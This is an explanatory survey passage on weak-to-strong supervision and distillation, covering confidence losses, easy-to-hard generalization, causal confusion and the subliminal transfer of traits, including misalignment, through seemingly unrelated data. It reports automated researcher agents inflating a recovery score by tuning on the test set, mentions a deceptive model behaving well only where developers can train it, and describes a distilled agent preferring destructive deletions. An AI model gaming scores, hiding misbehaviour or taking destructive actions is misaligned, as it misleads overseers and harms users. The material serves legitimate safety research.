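One possible reason is that the mistakes are hard for the student to express. According to *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), several theoretical papers take this approach or measure the gain by the *misfit*, the disagreement that remains between student and teacher after training. For predictions of a number with squared error, the connection takes only a few lines. Let $w$ be the teacher's prediction, $f$ the truth and $s$ the student's prediction, and let $\|g\|^2$ be the average of $g^2$ over the inputs. Suppose that the functions the student can represent form a convex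 set, meaning that any average of two of them is also in the set, and that $f$ is one of them. Training with unlimited data picks the $s$ in the set that is closest to $w$. Seen from that closest point, the directions to $w$ and to $f$ are at least 90 degrees apart, so by the geometry of triangles

$$\|s-f\|^2\;\le\;\|w-f\|^2-\|w-s\|^2 .$$

The student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit between student and teacher. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The student improves on the teacher because it can represent the truth but not all of the teacher's mistakes. The functions a neural network can represent don't generally form a convex set, but they do if only its last linear layer is trained.

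Another mechanism depends on which examples are in the data. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the student as learning from examples with simple patterns that the teacher also detects. Suppose a teacher marking proofs can spot only arithmetic slips. It correctly rejects proofs that contain both a slip and a gap in the logic, and a student that can see both faults may learn that gaps also make a proof wrong. The student can then reject a proof whose only fault is a gap, which the teacher would have passed. Without examples that contain both faults, the student could not learn from the teacher's labels to reject gaps.

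The student must already have a usable notion of a logical gap, which it gets from pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves, in a theoretical model, that without pretraining a strong student gets trapped by noise and fails to learn from a weak teacher. Pretraining starts the student close enough to the right solution that it can overcome the teacher's bias as it learns.

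Burns and colleagues tried to strengthen what the student already knew with a *confidence loss*. It replaces the teacher's probability $w$ that the answer is "yes" with

$$(1-\alpha)\,w+\alpha\,\hat p ,$$

where $\hat p$ is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. The weight $\alpha$ rises to 0.75 for the largest students. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the student thinks the answer is "no", the target becomes 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and training pushes the student toward its own view. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly hurt smaller students. The loss also can't tell knowledge from prejudice, so it would reinforce a confident error of the student's just as strongly.

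The problem may be harder when people are the teachers. Burns and colleagues point out that their students had little practice predicting the errors of small models, whereas future systems trained on human text will be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. The students' pretraining data also included human-level work on many of the tasks, which may have made the ability to do them at that level unusually easy to bring out. Burns and colleagues partly tested this second concern with a vision model pretrained without labels, and it still clearly outperformed AlexNet, the older and weaker network that supervised it.

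### From easy cases to hard ones

A weak teacher makes more mistakes on hard questions than on easy ones. Suppose that the 70% teacher is right on 90% of the easier half of the questions and guesses on the harder half, getting 50% right. Every question has a label, so both halves count as visited states. But the labels on the harder half contain no information about the right answers. If the teacher's mistakes there follow a pattern, such as preferring the longer answer, the student learns something false. How the student answers hard questions then depends mainly on how it generalizes from the easy ones.

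One response is to discard the labels the teacher is less sure of. Burns and colleagues trained only on the 5% to 20% of examples the teacher was most confident about. This helped when the teacher's accuracy was around 60%, but not when it was 70% to 80%. The remaining labels are more accurate, but they probably also come from easier questions, so the student is trained on even fewer hard ones.

Experiments on *easy-to-hard generalization* avoid wrong labels by training the student on correct answers to easy questions and then testing it on hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that this often worked about as well as training on hard questions. They used models with up to 70 billion parameters and questions from third-grade science to college level. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*,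 had less success with models that write solutions, which did worse when the training problems were easier or harder than the test problems. But reward models, which only judge solutions, could generalize from easy problems to harder ones.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, suspected that these studies had measured difficulty badly. Most of the earlier measures reflected what people find hard, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. Kordi and colleagues instead used the records of thousands of language models on six benchmarks. Their statistical model, borrowed from educational testing, gives each language model an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $\beta$, and sets the probability of a correct answer to

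$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}} .$$

The resulting difficulties had little relation to the human measures. The strongest correlation, 0.56, was with answer length in one mathematics benchmark, and many others were near zero or negative. Questions that are hard for people may therefore include many that are easy for a model, which would make easy-to-hard generalization look better than it is.

They then sorted each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. The gains were mostly limited to groups of similar difficulty and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. When the difference was large, a model could score lower than it had before training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, models trained on the easiest tenth did well on neighboring groups, but their scores fell quickly from about the middle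 of the difficulty range. The results were similar for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

Some of these training sets were very small. A tenth of the grade-school mathematics benchmark is about 130 questions, and the models had already learned to follow instructions, so training on any group may have helped little. MMLU-Pro had about 1,200 questions per group and showed the same decline, so it is the better evidence. The decline suggests that, in weak-to-strong supervision, correct labels on easy cases help the student less as the cases it must handle get harder. This fits the chess results, in which recovery was lowest when the teacher was much weaker than the student.

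Smaller steps between teacher and student can help in such cases. Burns and colleagues had a small model teach a slightly larger one, which then taught the next, and so on up to the largest. This improved results on chess but made little difference on language tasks and none on reward modeling, where a larger gap between teacher and student had not lowered recovery.

### Automated researchers and the recovery score

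In 2026, Anthropic gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. A model with half a billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion, which had to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

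Several of their methods use the student's own judgment to estimate how reliable each label is. One, which reached 0.78, collects the untrained student's preferences between answers under several differently worded prompts. It uses these preferences and the teacher's confidence to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong. It then corrects the labels, trains the student on them, and repeats the process with the improved student's preferences. This works only where the student's judgment is already informative. When Wen and colleagues tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data, the gain was 0.5 points, within the noise, because the model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels. The agents' best method carried over to checking mathematics and code, but another worked only for mathematics and failed for code, where the student's initial judgments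 were poorer.

The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning on the test set. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best. Some worked out correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The best method also transferred to mathematics and code, which is better evidence than the 0.97 that its success was not only due to this tuning.

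A high PGR shows that the student had the ability to do a task and that imperfect labels were enough to bring it out. It shows this only for the task tested. *BIRD* (2025) notes that weak-to-strong methods typically assume that teacher and student share a task, dataset and type of output. Measuring PGR also requires correct labels for the test, which people won't have for work they can't judge.

PGR is even less informative about an alignment property, because it is an average that ignores which mistakes remain. If a teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 78%, PGR is 0.9. The missing two points could be random errors, or they could be all the cases in which a false answer looks true to the teacher, if those make up 2% of the test. In the second case, the student has learned to say what the teacher would believe, but its PGR is still 0.9. If a developer used this student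 as a reward model, a chatbot trained on its scores would be rewarded for those false answers. Burns and colleagues measured the accuracy of their reward models but did not train anything against them, which they list as a question for later work.

Developers can also test behavior directly. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on automated researchers that trained models to avoid ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed on safety benchmarks. The best method also made the model safer in Petri, an automated audit that uses multi-turn conversations, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. These scores measure the behavior developers care about, but only on the inputs used in the benchmarks and the audit.

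## Why matching the teacher on visited states leaves other states undecided

Even with DAgger or on-policy distillation, some states never come up in training. The training loss doesn't constrain the student's behavior in those states, but training can still change that behavior.

### Equal losses, different students

Let $w(s)$ be the share of the training data that consists of state $s$. The training loss is

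$$L(\pi)=\sum_s w(s)\,\ell(s,\pi).$$

An unvisited state has $w(s)=0$, so it adds nothing to the loss, whatever the student does there. Two students that act identically in every visited state therefore have equal losses, even if they act differently in every other state. They also get the same score on any test that uses further examples of the visited states.

Suppose the teacher answers cooking questions and refuses dangerous requests, but the data contain only cooking questions. A student could refuse or comply with each of ten dangerous requests, which gives $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible patterns, all with the same loss on the data. Only one pattern matches the teacher, and adding more cooking questions would not rule out any of the others.

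Foster and colleagues' theorem covers only rollouts that start from the same kinds of situation as the teacher's, so it gives no guarantee for rollouts that start from other kinds. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) likewise notes that standard supervised learning has no formal guarantee on inputs from a different distribution, where trained models often do much worse.

### How training changes behavior outside the data

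The argument so far shows which students the loss allows, but not which one training will produce. If the student were a lookup table with a separate entry for each state, the entries for states outside the data would keep their initial values. But a neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so an update that corrects its answer in one state usually changes its answers in others.

A model with two weights illustrates this. Its output is $a+bf$, where $f$ is a flag in the prompt that is either 0 or 1. Before training, $a=0$ and $b=5$, so the output is 0 when the flag is 0 and 5 when it is 1. Every training example has $f=0$ and a target of 2. Gradient descent fits these examples perfectly by raising $a$ to 2. It does not change $b$, because $b$ is multiplied by zero in every example. The output for $f=1$ has now risen from 5 to 7, although no example had $f=1$. If $b$ had started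 at −1, the same training would have fit the examples equally well, but the output for $f=1$ would have moved from −1 to 1.

The optimizer and the architecture, as well as the starting weights, affect the model's output for $f=1$. Weight decay, an optimizer setting that steadily shrinks weights not needed to fit the data, would eventually bring $b$ to zero, and the model would then ignore the flag. An architecture with a separate weight for each value of the flag would have left the output for $f=1$ where it started. A single training example with $f=1$ would have determined the right output directly.

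For a network with parameters $\theta$ and output $g_\theta$, a small training step on state $s$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the output in another state $s'$ by approximately

$$-\eta\,\nabla_\theta g_\theta(s')\cdot\nabla_\theta \ell(s,\theta).$$

The product is zero when the two states depend on different parameters, as in a lookup table. In a large network it is rarely zero, and its cumulative effect over thousands of steps is hard to predict.

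Training a language model on a narrow task can change how it behaves on very different ones. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* describes a model that learned to give outdated names for birds and then behaved as if it were in the 19th century when asked about other things. Training on narrow harmful data can also make a model misbehave broadly, though unevenly. Qu and Joe-Wong (2026) found that misbehavior appears more readily when the test prompts share an underlying structure with the training prompts. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train beneficial traits in a single domain and saw improvements in seemingly unrelated ones.

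Models that researchers have deliberately prepared show most clearly how much the starting weights can determine the outcome. In one experiment, two sets of prompts contained the same questions and differed only in a short opening phrase. The researchers first fine-tuned a model on a mixture of policies that treated the two phrases differently. Reinforcement learning on either set then reduced performance on the other to zero.

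### The brake light

Many policies can fit the same demonstrations, and some rely on a cue that only happens to accompany the teacher's actions. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a student that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The student achieves a low training loss by learning to brake when the light is on. It drives badly on the road because the light stays off until something else applies the brake. An identical network that can't see the dashboard learns to brake for pedestrians and drives well.

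Suppose the recording has 1,000 frames, including ten stops of 20 frames each. A rule that brakes exactly when the brake light is on fails on the first frame of each stop, when the light is still off, and on the first frame after the stop, when the light is still on. The rule matches the driver in 98% of frames, but a car that follows it never starts to brake. The 2% of frames where it fails are the only evidence in the recording against the rule.

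To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the teacher's previous action to what the student could see in five simple control tasks and video games. In the games, the action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. All the students reached nearly zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they had lower held-out loss but scored worse.

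They also cite another group's results from a realistic driving game. A student that could see the car's recent path predicted the held-out demonstrations better than one that couldn't, but drove only about half as far and had about twice as many collisions.

More demonstrations of the same kind add little, because the light and the braking still occur together in nearly every frame. De Haan and colleagues therefore trained one network that could act with any subset of its inputs switched off. They searched for the right subset either by running the candidates and comparing their total rewards, or by asking the teacher about the states where the candidates disagreed most. On two simple control tasks, a few dozen runs were enough to find the true causes of the teacher's actions. Asking the teacher also worked on those tasks, with far fewer queries than DAgger needed, but it did not work on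 the video games. The search requires inputs that are already separated into meaningful variables, so a camera image has to be converted first.

### Causal confusion in newer robots

Robot policies developed since 2019 often avoid the worst of these failures. Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, gave modern policies a window of past images in tasks that can't be done from the current image alone. In one, a simulated robot enters a seven-digit password on buttons that change places in every run, so it has to keep track of how many it has pressed. The policy with past images succeeded 56% of the time. This was partly because it predicted many actions at a time, which is called action chunking. Success fell sharply when the policy learned to predict 10 actions at a time instead of 50.

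Mark and colleagues then tried to help the policy by also training it to report how many buttons it had pressed, a count it needs for the task. Its reports became more accurate on new demonstrations, but on its own runs their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and success at the task fell from 56% to 19%. The extra supervision on the teacher's states had made the policy rely more on features that were reliable only in those states.

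They concluded that the bottleneck is coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and demonstrations include very few of them. Their method keeps only the images from important moments, such as a button press, so a run with a few fumbles looks much like a clean demonstration. On four tasks with real robots, its success rate was 70% higher than the best alternative's.

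Large datasets don't automatically solve the problem either. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three policies trained on a collection of more than a million robot runs. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, all three picked up a can of Coke instead, a task from a different part of the collection. In a second test, they fine-tuned a policy called π0 on two groups of demonstrations, one with camera position A and instruction C, and the other with camera position B and instruction D. Given instruction D with the camera in position A, the robot carried out C. The training data fit "follow the instruction" and "follow the camera" equally well, because each instruction appeared with only one camera position.

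For two equally large datasets that have no camera positions or instructions in common, the study measures how strongly the two factors go together with

$$\frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ is the total variety within the datasets, in bits. With one camera position and one instruction in each, $C=0$ and the value is 1, so the camera gives away the instruction completely. With four equally common positions and four equally common instructions in each, $C=8$ and the value is 1/3. Overlap between the datasets weakens the link further, and it disappears if both contain the same positions and the same instructions in equal proportions. *What Matters, When?* (2026) still describes robustness to irrelevant visual details as an unresolved problem in pretrained robot policies.

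### Students that don't match the teacher on its own data

Unlike the two students in the opening argument, real students often don't match the teacher perfectly in every visited state. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) studies a student's *fidelity* (how closely its predictions match the teacher's) separately from its accuracy. The paper's main task is sorting small photographs into 100 categories.

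A student with the same architecture as its teacher could in principle copy it perfectly, but the two gave the same top answer on fewer than 80% of test images, even after Stanton and colleagues added 50,000 synthetic images to the training data. With little data, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which was possible only because it had failed to copy the teacher exactly. On an easier task, recognizing handwritten digits with a small network, agreement rose above 99%.

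Stanton and colleagues considered two explanations. One is that, as described above, the data don't determine what the student should do on other images. The other is that training fails to find a student that matches the teacher even on the training images. More varied data helped a little with the first problem but made the second worse. The most heavily altered images lowered agreement on the training data to about 60%, even though the student could in principle have copied the teacher exactly.

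A simpler experiment suggested that optimization was the main obstacle to matching the teacher. A small student agreed with its teacher on 79% of training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, the student settled on a different and worse solution. At 37.5%, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Starting the student from the weights the teacher had before training made no difference to agreement on test images, which was about 77% either way.

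Later work has found the same gap. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), students never fully agreed with their teachers, though on small datasets those that agreed more also gained more from distillation. For language models, *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) cites evidence that an accurate student doesn't necessarily agree with its teacher, and argues for comparing complete answers because agreement on the next token covers only one step. Students may also differ from their teachers in ways that accuracy tests don't measure. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that distillation can change a model's social biases without affecting its usual scores.

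### Training a model on what it already does

In 2026, a group of AI safety researchers tested the underdetermination problem in large language models, mostly one with 235 billion parameters. They trained a model on prompts where it already behaved as desired, which they call *behavior-compatible training*, and then tested it on prompts where it had behaved differently. One reason to study this is that a deceptive model might behave well on every prompt its developers can train on, and they would want to know whether further training on good behavior also changes what the model does elsewhere.

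In one experiment, each training prompt contained a tag asking for an answer in English, and a student model learned from English answers written by GPT-4o mini. Before training, the student obeyed the tag at least 95% of the time. Two rules fit the training data, "follow the tag" and "always answer in English". After training, the student answered in English even when the tag asked for Spanish. GPT-4o mini would have followed the Spanish tag, so the student ended up with a behavior that neither model had before.

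In another experiment, the prompt included an instruction to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise, but the flag was 0 in every training prompt. After training, the model mentioned elephants even when the flag was 1. Nearly all of the experiments with flags had the same result.

A model that can no longer follow any instruction would also ignore tags and flags, so the researchers counted a change as a *transfer* only if the model kept more than 90% of its original score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They later required the same on a set of olympiad problems and a test of following instructions.

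The study compared four kinds of training: fine-tuning on another model's answers, fine-tuning on the model's own answers, and reinforcement learning with two different rewards. Fine-tuning on another model's answers caused transfer most often. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers looked better under the stricter requirements because it did less damage to other abilities.

Small changes to the prompts often reversed the result:

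| Request in the training prompts | Request in the test prompts | What the model did on the test prompts after training |
|---|---|---|
| English | Spanish | Answered in English |
| Spanish | English | Followed the request |
| English, French or German | Spanish | Followed the request |
| English, British English or Scottish English | Spanish | Answered in some form of English |
| Mention elephants | Mention cats | Followed the request |
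| Mention plants | Mention animals | Mentioned plants |

Varied data helped when the variety forced the model to keep using the instruction. A model that has to choose between English, French and German can't ignore the tag, and it then also follows a request for Spanish. Choosing between three varieties of English creates much less need to use the tag. Unrelated variety didn't help. When 90% of the training data came from ordinary instruction-following datasets, the transfer usually still happened, and it required fewer of the original examples than before.

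The learning rate also mattered more than the researchers expected. In some cases, a high rate removed the old behavior, but a rate ten times lower failed to remove it even with sixty times as many steps. Someone who tried only the low rate might conclude that the old behavior was robust to training.

One reader objected that the transfers might be part of a general decline in following instructions, like the one Thinking Machines Lab saw when it trained Qwen3-32B on its own answers. The reader acknowledged that this wouldn't explain the transfers under reinforcement learning. The researchers replied that many transfers had occurred at a low learning rate, where they saw too little general decline to account for them. They conceded that some runs at high learning rates had done more damage than they would like, and tightened their requirements. The results with several languages also count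 against the objection, since a general decline should have made the model ignore the Spanish tag there too.

The researchers have no general explanation for when transfer happens. Weight decay could make a model ignore a flag that never changes, as it did in the two-weight example, but this doesn't explain why the model loses its response to the flag before it loses other unused abilities. Another idea is that the model learns whichever rule makes the training task easier. This fits the experiments with several languages, but nobody can precisely measure how much easier a rule makes the task. Because so much depends on wording, the researchers doubt that a short general theory exists. A developer who wants to know how a student behaves on a new kind of prompt therefore has to test it on such prompts.

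### Chat answers that damage mathematics

Training on another model's answers can also change abilities unrelated to the training prompts. In related experiments, researchers fine-tuned several language models on other models' answers to everyday chat requests, then tested them on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Scores on MMLU and on following simple instructions mostly held up, but some of the fine-tuned models became much worse at MATH-500 and at olympiad problems, which usually take long reasoning. Removing the few mathematics questions from the chat data made no difference.

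Qwen students also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger models, so a weak teacher does not seem to be the cause. The researchers think the student picks up the teacher's style of reasoning, which it has not practiced. For example, Qwen models normally format their mathematics heavily, but they stopped doing so after training on answers from a small Llama model.

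Several tests support this explanation:

- A small amount of training on chat answers that the student had written before the fine-tuning usually restored most of its performance, although these answers had nothing to do with the benchmarks.
- Performance also improved when the researchers supplied the beginning of a solution in the student's original style.
- Fine-tuning on lists of three-digit numbers from the same teacher did much less damage, as one would expect if the problem is the style of reasoning.
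- When the researchers labeled the other model's answers "mode B" and mixed in an equal number of "mode A" examples, the student got worse only when the test prompt asked for mode B.

The last result held when all of the Qwen models' weights were updated, but a Llama model with 70 billion parameters then got worse in both modes and recovered less fully. A developer who used only tests with short answers would miss the damage.

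### Asking the teacher about altered text

If ordinary text leaves much of the teacher's behavior undetermined, a developer could also collect the teacher's predictions on other inputs. In *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (2026), Cai, Dong and colleagues tried this while training small language models from scratch. For an early part of training, they altered the text given to both models and trained the student to match the teacher's predictions on it. They used ordinary distillation for the rest of training.

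They altered the input by adding small random amounts of eight other tokens to each token, mixing two documents position by position, or merging neighboring tokens into one position. Merging neighbors worked best. Compared with ordinary distillation, it lowered the student's loss on normal text by 0.025 nats for a model with 135 million parameters and by 0.020 nats for one with half a billion. A nat is a unit of log-probability, so the students gave the correct next token about 2.5% and 2% more probability on average. These gains are small, but in the smaller model ordinary distillation had gained only 0.017 nats over training without a teacher. The larger student's average accuracy on seven tasks also rose from 52.5% to 53.5%.

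Too little alteration barely changed the teacher's predictions, and too much made the student perform worse than one trained by ordinary distillation. This may be why Stanton and colleagues had found that training on noise or unrelated images lowered both accuracy and fidelity.

Cai and colleagues suggest that the noise in the random-token method stops the student from fitting unstable details of the teacher's predictions, so that it learns the more stable patterns. Their further tests suggest that the benefit doesn't come mainly from learning how the teacher behaves outside normal text. The student still got about 90% of the benefit when only the teacher received altered text, but only about a third when only the student did. They also measured how each model's predictions changed in response to a small alteration, and found almost no correlation between student and teacher, with or without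 the special training.

The method therefore improves the student on normal text without making it match the teacher more closely on other inputs. Unlike Pomerleau's shifted images, the altered text doesn't show situations the student will meet in use. Cai and colleagues leave open how to choose inputs more useful than random alterations, and whether the gains persist in larger models.

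## Why students resemble their teachers on inputs never trained on

Many different students could fit the same data, but the one that training produces often behaves like its teacher on inputs the data never covered. This happens even when the data seem unrelated to the behavior, so removing examples of a teacher's bad behavior from the data doesn't reliably prevent the student from learning it.

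### Owls in lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". They discarded every answer that broke a strict format and fine-tuned the original model, the student, on the rest. The student's preference for owls rose substantially, although the data never mentioned an animal. For comparison, they trained another student on numbers the model wrote without the owl prompt.

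The researchers call this *subliminal learning*, the transfer of a teacher's trait through data with no visible connection to the trait. Preferences for several other animals and for trees also transferred. So did misalignment, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another experiment, a misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct answers with harmless reasoning. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

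The effect depended on which model was the student. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5. This is evidence against the explanation that the filters missed a hidden reference to the trait, because a hidden reference to owls should have influenced both students. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. As weaker evidence against hidden references, Cloud and colleagues searched for them with language-model classifiers and by reading many examples themselves, and found nothing reliable.

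The effect also appears in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The student learned to classify digits even though it trained only on inputs that weren't handwritten digits, and only to match teacher outputs other than the scores for the ten digits.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain these results. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and let $v$ be the small change in weights that produced the teacher. For a network with a single output $g_\theta$, the teacher's output in state $s$ is then higher than the student's by about $\nabla_\theta g_\theta(s)\cdot v$. A small step of gradient descent on half the squared difference changes the student's weights by

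$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,\big(\nabla_\theta g_\theta(s)\cdot v\big)\,\nabla_\theta g_\theta(s),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by $v$:

$$v\cdot\Delta\theta=\eta\,\big(\nabla_\theta g_\theta(s)\cdot v\big)^2\;\ge\;0 .$$

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher, whatever the state $s$ is. If the teacher came from a gradient step on some loss, such as one that is low when the model names owls, then $v$ is the direction in which that loss falls fastest. A small enough step by the student therefore can't raise that loss.

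The two-weight model from the previous section shows how this can transfer a behavior. Its output is $a+bf$, and both teacher and student start with $a=0$ and $b=5$. One training step on prompts with $f=1$ raises both of the teacher's weights by 0.1, so its output for $f=1$ rises from 5 to 5.2. The student then trains to copy the teacher only on prompts with $f=0$, where the teacher's output is now 0.1. This raises the student's $a$ to 0.1 and does not change its $b$. The student's output for $f=1$ therefore rises from 5 to 5.1, half of the teacher's increase, although it never trained on such a prompt.

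The theorem's guarantee covers only the loss that produced the teacher, so the student can move away from the teacher on some inputs. If $f$ could also be −2, the teacher's output there would have fallen from −10 to −10.1, while the student's would have risen to −9.9. The theorem also assumes three conditions that the owl experiment didn't meet: teacher and student each take a single small step, the student sees the teacher's full output instead of sampled tokens, and the data is unfiltered.

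One reader objected that the bound is weak because it allows the student's step to be at right angles to the teacher's direction. Someone who knew only the theorem might expect such a step from training on lists of numbers, which have so little to do with owls. A coauthor of the theorem agreed that he would not have predicted the owl result from it, but he still thought it informative to rule out movement away from the teacher and to learn that this depends on a shared starting point. The formula also implies that each training input moves the student toward the teacher in proportion to the square of the difference between their outputs on it, so inputs on which the two already agree transfer almost nothing.

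### Separating the teacher from the text

In distillation, the text can come from one model and the target probabilities from another. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, used this to test which one determines what the student inherits.

The misaligned teachers were ordinary chat models fine-tuned on harmful answers in a single area, such as medical advice or critiques of financial plans. A typical harmful answer told a user who felt better that it was fine to stop taking an antidepressant. Each student started from the same chat model as its teacher, but without the harmful fine-tuning. It trained on the teacher's answers to 240 harmless prompts about topics from cooking to philosophy. A language-model judge removed any answers that looked unsafe.

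The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers given by students based on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four teachers. The teachers averaged 83.3% and the original model 6.7%.

| Training method | Broad prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Off-policy distillation on the teacher's full probabilities | 71.5 | 31.8 |

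The on-policy result is the most surprising, because these students never trained on anything the teacher wrote. Across all twelve teachers, the on-policy students gave misaligned answers 41.2% of the time and the off-policy students 39.9%. The rate was 52.1% for the teachers and 29.8% for students fine-tuned on text. Results were similar in two other model families.

Askin and colleagues tested whether on-policy training had only reinforced the occasional bad answer that the student wrote by chance. They had the judge remove such answers before each update. The filter kept 80% to 85% of the text and made almost no difference. The Llama students gave misaligned answers 39.6% of the time with the filter and 39.3% without it.

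Training on mathematics problems transferred much less misalignment, although the students saw more than six times as many answers. The formula would lead one to expect this, since a teacher that gives dangerous medical advice may solve equations almost exactly as the original model does. Still, some misalignment transferred. In a separate off-policy test with 2,000 of the problems, students reached 28.0% when trained on the teacher's solutions and 21.8% when trained on the reference solutions that came with the problems. The teacher wrote none of the reference solutions, so filtering them could not have helped.

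The researchers also paired a teacher misaligned in one area with text from a model misaligned in another, to see which model sets the pattern of misbehavior. All the text answered the same harmless prompts. The last two columns show how often, in percent, the Llama students misbehaved on each kind of request.

| Area in which the teacher was misaligned | Area in which the writer was misaligned | Medical advice | Financial critiques |
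|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Medical advice | 85.8 | 42.2 |
| Medical advice | Financial critiques | 85.8 | 42.0 |
| Financial critiques | Medical advice | 35.5 | 54.2 |
| Financial critiques | Financial critiques | 31.3 | 65.5 |

Changing which model wrote the text affected the medical teacher's students little and the financial teacher's students somewhat more, but in both cases the students misbehaved most in their teacher's area. Training students to match a misaligned teacher's probabilities worked just as well when the original, aligned model had written the text.

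The same process can also repair a model. Off-policy training on the broad prompts with an aligned teacher reduced the rate of harmful answers from misaligned Llama students from 75.3% to 0.4%. The rate fell to 3.3% even when the training text consisted of the harmful answers that had originally misaligned the students, because the aligned teacher gave those answers low probability. Training repaired the students more completely than it had damaged them, since students of misaligned teachers never became as misaligned as their teachers. Askin and colleagues suggest this is because the models had undergone extensive safety training before the experiments. If so, a model without that training might not recover as easily.

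These experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the teacher and student always had the same starting weights. They show that the teacher's probabilities can matter more than the text, but not that a teacher from a different model family would have the same influence.

### How much of a teacher's damage the student inherits

Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, varied how badly a teacher misbehaved. They weakened two chat models by subtracting from their internal activations a direction associated with refusing requests. The weakened models answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and students that started from the same chat models trained on the answers. The researchers then measured how many of 100 harmful requests each model complied with. They define the transfer ratio as

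$$\tau=\frac{\text{student}-\text{control student}}{\text{weakened teacher}-\text{original teacher}},$$

where each term is a compliance rate and the control student learned from the unweakened teacher. The control students complied with 2% of requests for Llama-2 and 6% for Qwen2.5.

| Model | Strength of the weakening | Weakened teacher | Student | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.10 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
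| Llama-2 | 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Llama-2 | 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Llama-2 | 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.10 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.15 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.20 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.25 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

The Llama-2 student stayed almost as safe as the control even when its teacher complied with nearly half of the harmful requests. The Qwen2.5 student was already somewhat less safe after imitating a teacher that complied with 23%. Konig and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's safety training holds up until the teacher is badly compromised. The figures are rough because there were only 100 test requests, and the 25% for the Llama-2 student has a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 34%. The study did not subtract a random direction of the same size, which would have shown whether any disturbance of the teacher can make a student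 less safe.

### Agents trained on filtered plans

A teacher agent can pass on a preference for deleting things even when none of the student's training examples deletes anything. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) created a teacher by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 tasks in which deletion was the right response. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as listing files or writing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete", "purge" or "wipe", and trained the student, a copy of the original model, on the rest.

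On 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with an account that had unusual login activity, the student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The student's rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs.

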